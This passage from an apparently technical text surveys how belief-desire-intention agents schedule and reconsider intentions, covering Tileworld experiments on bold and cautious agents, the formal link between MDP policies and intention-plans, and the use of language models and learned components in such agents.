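After a set number of repetitions, the agent takes the next step with the best estimated result. Using the best simulation instead of the average makes sense because the agent itself will choose the later steps. However, the simulations include only the agent's own steps, not other changes in the world.

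The scheduler compares results first by the number of goals achieved and then by fairness, which Yao and Logan measure as 1 divided by the variance in the time the agent takes to achieve its goals. If the surroundings change quickly, the scheduler considers coverage before fairness. An intention's coverage is the percentage of world states in which the agent would have a usable plan for it. An intention with low coverage is more likely to become impossible, so the agent should work on it while it can.

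Yao and Logan tested the scheduler on artificial problems and on a simulated passenger lift, in both static and changing conditions. They report that it achieved more goals, or achieved them with less variation in time, than round robin, first in first out and two more elaborate methods, and that it needed only modest extra computation.

The scheduler comes closer to choosing among ranked worlds than anything in the basic AgentSpeak cycle, because it compares complete courses of events. But the agent has already decided which main goals to adopt. If the robot has adopted both delivering and recharging as goals, the scheduler ranks w2, in which it achieves both, above w1, in which it only delivers. Yao and Logan treat all goals as equally important and note that weights would be easy to add. With separate weights of 5 for delivering and 3 for recharging, the robot would still do both, as it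 does under the additive ordering.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

These methods determine what an agent does next, but not when it should stop and reconsider. Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld to study that question (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear on a grid at rates that the experimenter controls. The agent follows the 1988 design with a filter and an override, and the experimenter can change how easily a new hole triggers deliberation. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best setting to depend on the surroundings. Their first results were preliminary and showed no clear advantage in ignoring new options, since deliberation in such a simple world took little time.

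David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the game in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). There are no tiles, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the total value of the holes that appeared, and varied three things:

- how fast the world changed relative to the agent's own speed
- how long the agent took to make a plan
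- how many steps it carried out before planning again

A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones wasted time on planning. When it changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared, though longer planning times favoured bold agents.

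A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a hole worth 1 point is always available 10 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and the hole disappears with a fixed probability in each unit. A bold agent plans once and walks all the way, even if the hole disappears. A cautious agent checks the hole and plans again before each step. A third agent plans once but gives up as soon as it sees that the hole has gone. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

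| Time to plan | Chance the hole disappears per unit | Bold | Cautious | Bold, but notices disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

*Average points per 100 units of time.*

If planning takes a full unit of time, the cautious agent needs 20 units to reach a hole that the bold one reaches in 11, so in a fast-changing world it rarely arrives before the hole disappears. The third agent does best in every row because it is assumed to notice an empty square instantly.

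Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to particular events. Bold agents did considerably better when they reconsidered on seeing that their target had disappeared, and reacting to the appearance of a nearer hole could help further. This supports the idea behind Cariani's rule, that reconsidering in response to a relevant, easily checked signal is better than reconsidering on a fixed schedule, at least where the agent can detect such signals without effort.

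In *Intention Reconsideration in Complex Environments* (2000), Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge extended the earlier work. Besides the speed of change, they varied how much of the grid the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked. They too found that no single policy was best in all conditions.

In later work with Simon Parsons, collected in *The Theory and Practice of Intention Reconsideration* (2004), they let the agent decide during the run whether to reconsider. One method uses the two numbers that Cariani criticises. The other treats reconsideration as a decision problem under uncertainty and solves it in advance, so the agent only has to look up the answer. In their tests, these adaptive agents generally did at least as well as agents with a fixed policy.

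These historical results come from very small simulated worlds, in which the agent had one kind of task and the experimenters set the time it took to plan. They are good evidence that the value of commitment depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes, but a designer can't use them to decide how often a warehouse robot or a software assistant should reconsider.

### From intentions to policies and back

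A Markov decision process offers an agent a way to avoid reconsideration altogether. The agent computes a policy in advance that gives the best action for every state, so no change in its situation leaves it without an answer. The difficulty is the number of states. If every square of a grid either has a hole or does not, and the agent can be on any square, there are at most

n² × 2^(n²)

states for an n-by-n grid. A 4-by-4 grid has 1,048,576 states, the same as the number of worlds with twenty yes-or-no facts. A 5-by-5 grid has about 839 million.

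In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (2006), Simari and Parsons summarise experiments they published in 2004 on a simplified Tileworld. Whenever they could compute an exact policy, an agent following it did better than a BDI agent. The BDI agent could handle problems too large for an exact solution, and it did better than agents with approximate policies on some relatively small problems. This suggests that the BDI design is most useful when an agent cannot compute the best policy, as Bratman and colleagues had argued. But the experiments covered only one simple game and the approximation methods of the time.

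The 2006 paper concerns how the two designs relate formally. An intention in their sense is a state the agent has committed itself to reaching, and an intention-plan, or i-plan, is a sequence of actions ψ₁, …, ψₚ that should lead there. The i-plan obeys a policy π if, in every state s the agent expects to pass through, it contains the action the policy prescribes:

π(sᵢ₋₁) = ψᵢ for each i from 1 to p.

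Simari and Parsons argue that the best i-plan obeys the optimal policy if the agent always picks the best intention and then the best i-plan for it. In the simplest case, the agent knows which state it is in and its actions always have the expected effect. The agent that follows i-plans and the agent that follows the policy must also consider equally good states in the same order, or they may break ties differently.

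They have to value the future in the same way too. One formula that Simari and Parsons suggest for an i-plan divides each reward by the number of the step that earns it:

V(ψ) = R(s₀, ψ₁)/1 + R(s₁, ψ₂)/2 + … + R(sₚ₋₁, ψₚ)/p.

A reward of 6 at the third step is then worth 2, while a reward of 5 at the second step is worth 2.5. If rewards were instead reduced by 10% for each step of delay, the 6 would be worth more, at 4.86 compared with 4.5. Simari and Parsons present their formula as only one possibility, but the result holds only if both agents use the same one.

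They extend the claim to actions with uncertain effects, but there it holds only if the agent values an i-plan by what it would go on to do after a surprise, including making a new plan. Suppose the free road is open with probability 0.7. If it is blocked, the robot can turn back and deliver by the toll road, for a utility of 4.5. This policy has an expected utility of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 5.55, which is better than the 5 from taking the toll road at once. But an i-plan is a fixed sequence that doesn't provide for surprises. If the robot drives up the free road and comes home when it is blocked, it has an expected utility of only 4.5. The best fixed sequence therefore uses the toll road, even though the best policy starts with the free road.

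Simari and Parsons use the same result to explain why BDI agents seldom choose optimally. A BDI agent usually picks an intention before it works out a plan, so it commits before it knows how likely the intention is to succeed and what resources it will take.

Their algorithm extracts an intention from a policy by following the policy from the current state, assuming each action has its most likely effect, until it reaches a state better than its neighbours. That state becomes the intention, and the actions along the way become the i-plan. From the robot's best policy, the algorithm extracts the intention of reaching w1 by the free road. It leaves out the instruction to turn back if the road is blocked, which is what made the policy better than taking the toll road.

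The algorithm turns an i-plan into a policy by giving increasing values to the steps of the plan and 0 to everything else. A plan with utility 1 and three steps gets the values 1, 2 and 3, so an agent that always moves towards higher values follows the plan. Value iteration, a standard method, then spreads these values to neighbouring states. If the agent stops the calculation early, it still has a usable policy, but after a mishap it may take the shortest way back to its old path instead of the best way to its goal.

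With several i-plans, the numbering continues from one to the next. If two plans of equal utility have three steps each, the steps of the second get 4, 5 and 6 times that utility. The agent uses these numbers to decide what order to do things in, and we should not read them as measures of desirability.

We can also build one policy that covers everything a BDI agent would ever do by running its deliberation in every possible state and recording the result. Simari and Parsons concede that this would take at least as much computation as solving the decision process directly. They see more practical promise in plans that leave out detail. For example, an agent crossing a building can plan from room to room, treating all the positions in a room as one state. It can then work out a smaller policy for each room. They propose this as a way to divide large problems but do not test it in the paper.

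Later work infers intentions from the behaviour of agents whose policy is hidden. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, observe an agent and estimate how often it takes each action in each type of situation and what happens next. A person then suggests desires the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how strongly the agent intends each one at a given moment. Unlike Simari and Parsons, they don't need the agent's rewards. But the method can only test desires that someone has thought of, and its results depend on how that person divides the world into types of situation.

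### Learned components and language models

In the programs described so far, a person writes the plans and the rules for choosing among them. A learned component could supply either. A language model might propose a plan missing from the robot's library, which would add to the options, or rank the applicable plans, which would replace the option selection function.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Michael Ahn and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a robot system that is an early example of the second kind, although it isn't a BDI program. A language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step in an instruction, and a learned value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation. The robot multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product. In tests in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills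 84% of the time and carried out the whole task successfully 74% of the time. Reporting both figures separates errors of choice from errors of execution.

This method ranks single steps, so it could send the delivery robot to recharge, as the additive ordering does, unless the model's estimate of usefulness already accounts for lateness.

The October 2025 survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* classifies these agents by the part of the BDI cycle that the learned component performs. It covers revising beliefs, generating options, filtering desires into intentions, and acting. It also includes language-model agents whose designers never called them BDI, on the grounds that a written description of the world can serve as a set of beliefs.

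The survey's six research questions concern how designers combine the two approaches, which component a model replaces, how they represent beliefs, desires and intentions, what kind of model they use, how they train it, and whether the software is available to run. None concerns whether learned components make better choices than hand-written rules in the same agent. The survey lists better decisions among the advantages of adding learning, but this classification can't show how large the advantage is.

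Andrea Agiollo and Andrea Omicini, who wrote the paper, are more concerned about how people build these systems. Following Alessandro Ricci and colleagues, who propose using generative models at key points of the BDI cycle, they warn against discarding beliefs, goals and intentions as separate components just because a single model seems to work without them. Their argument is about sound software engineering, but intention as choice gives a further reason to keep the components separate. If the menu, the ranking and the adopted plan are all implicit in one model's output, an observer can't easily tell whether a change of course came from a new option, a new preference or a failure to remember the plan.

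Designers could use the theory's earlier conditions on choice to test a model that ranks options. They could remove a plan the model didn't choose, or list the same plans in a different order, and check whether the choice stays the same. α requires that it does when a rejected plan is removed. If the choice varies at random between runs, as it does for an agent that samples worlds, they would have to measure how often the model picks each plan. They can run these tests without knowing the model's utilities.

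Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, considers an assistant that stays with its user all day and must decide whether to act at all. In one example, a warning from an important work system, several family messages about a school event and a health alert arrive close together. The assistant should raise the warning at once, leave the health alert until there is a pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages instead reported that a child was on the way to hospital, the assistant should raise them first.

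This resembles the choice that AgentSpeak's event selection function makes, and a queue that takes the oldest event first would often choose the wrong one. Dias Ferreira proposes an "activation gate" that weighs the situation against the assistant's commitments, authority and uncertainty to decide whether to act, ask, monitor, wait or do nothing. The paper proposes scenarios for a benchmark but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether such a gate would interrupt people at better moments than a simple list of priorities.
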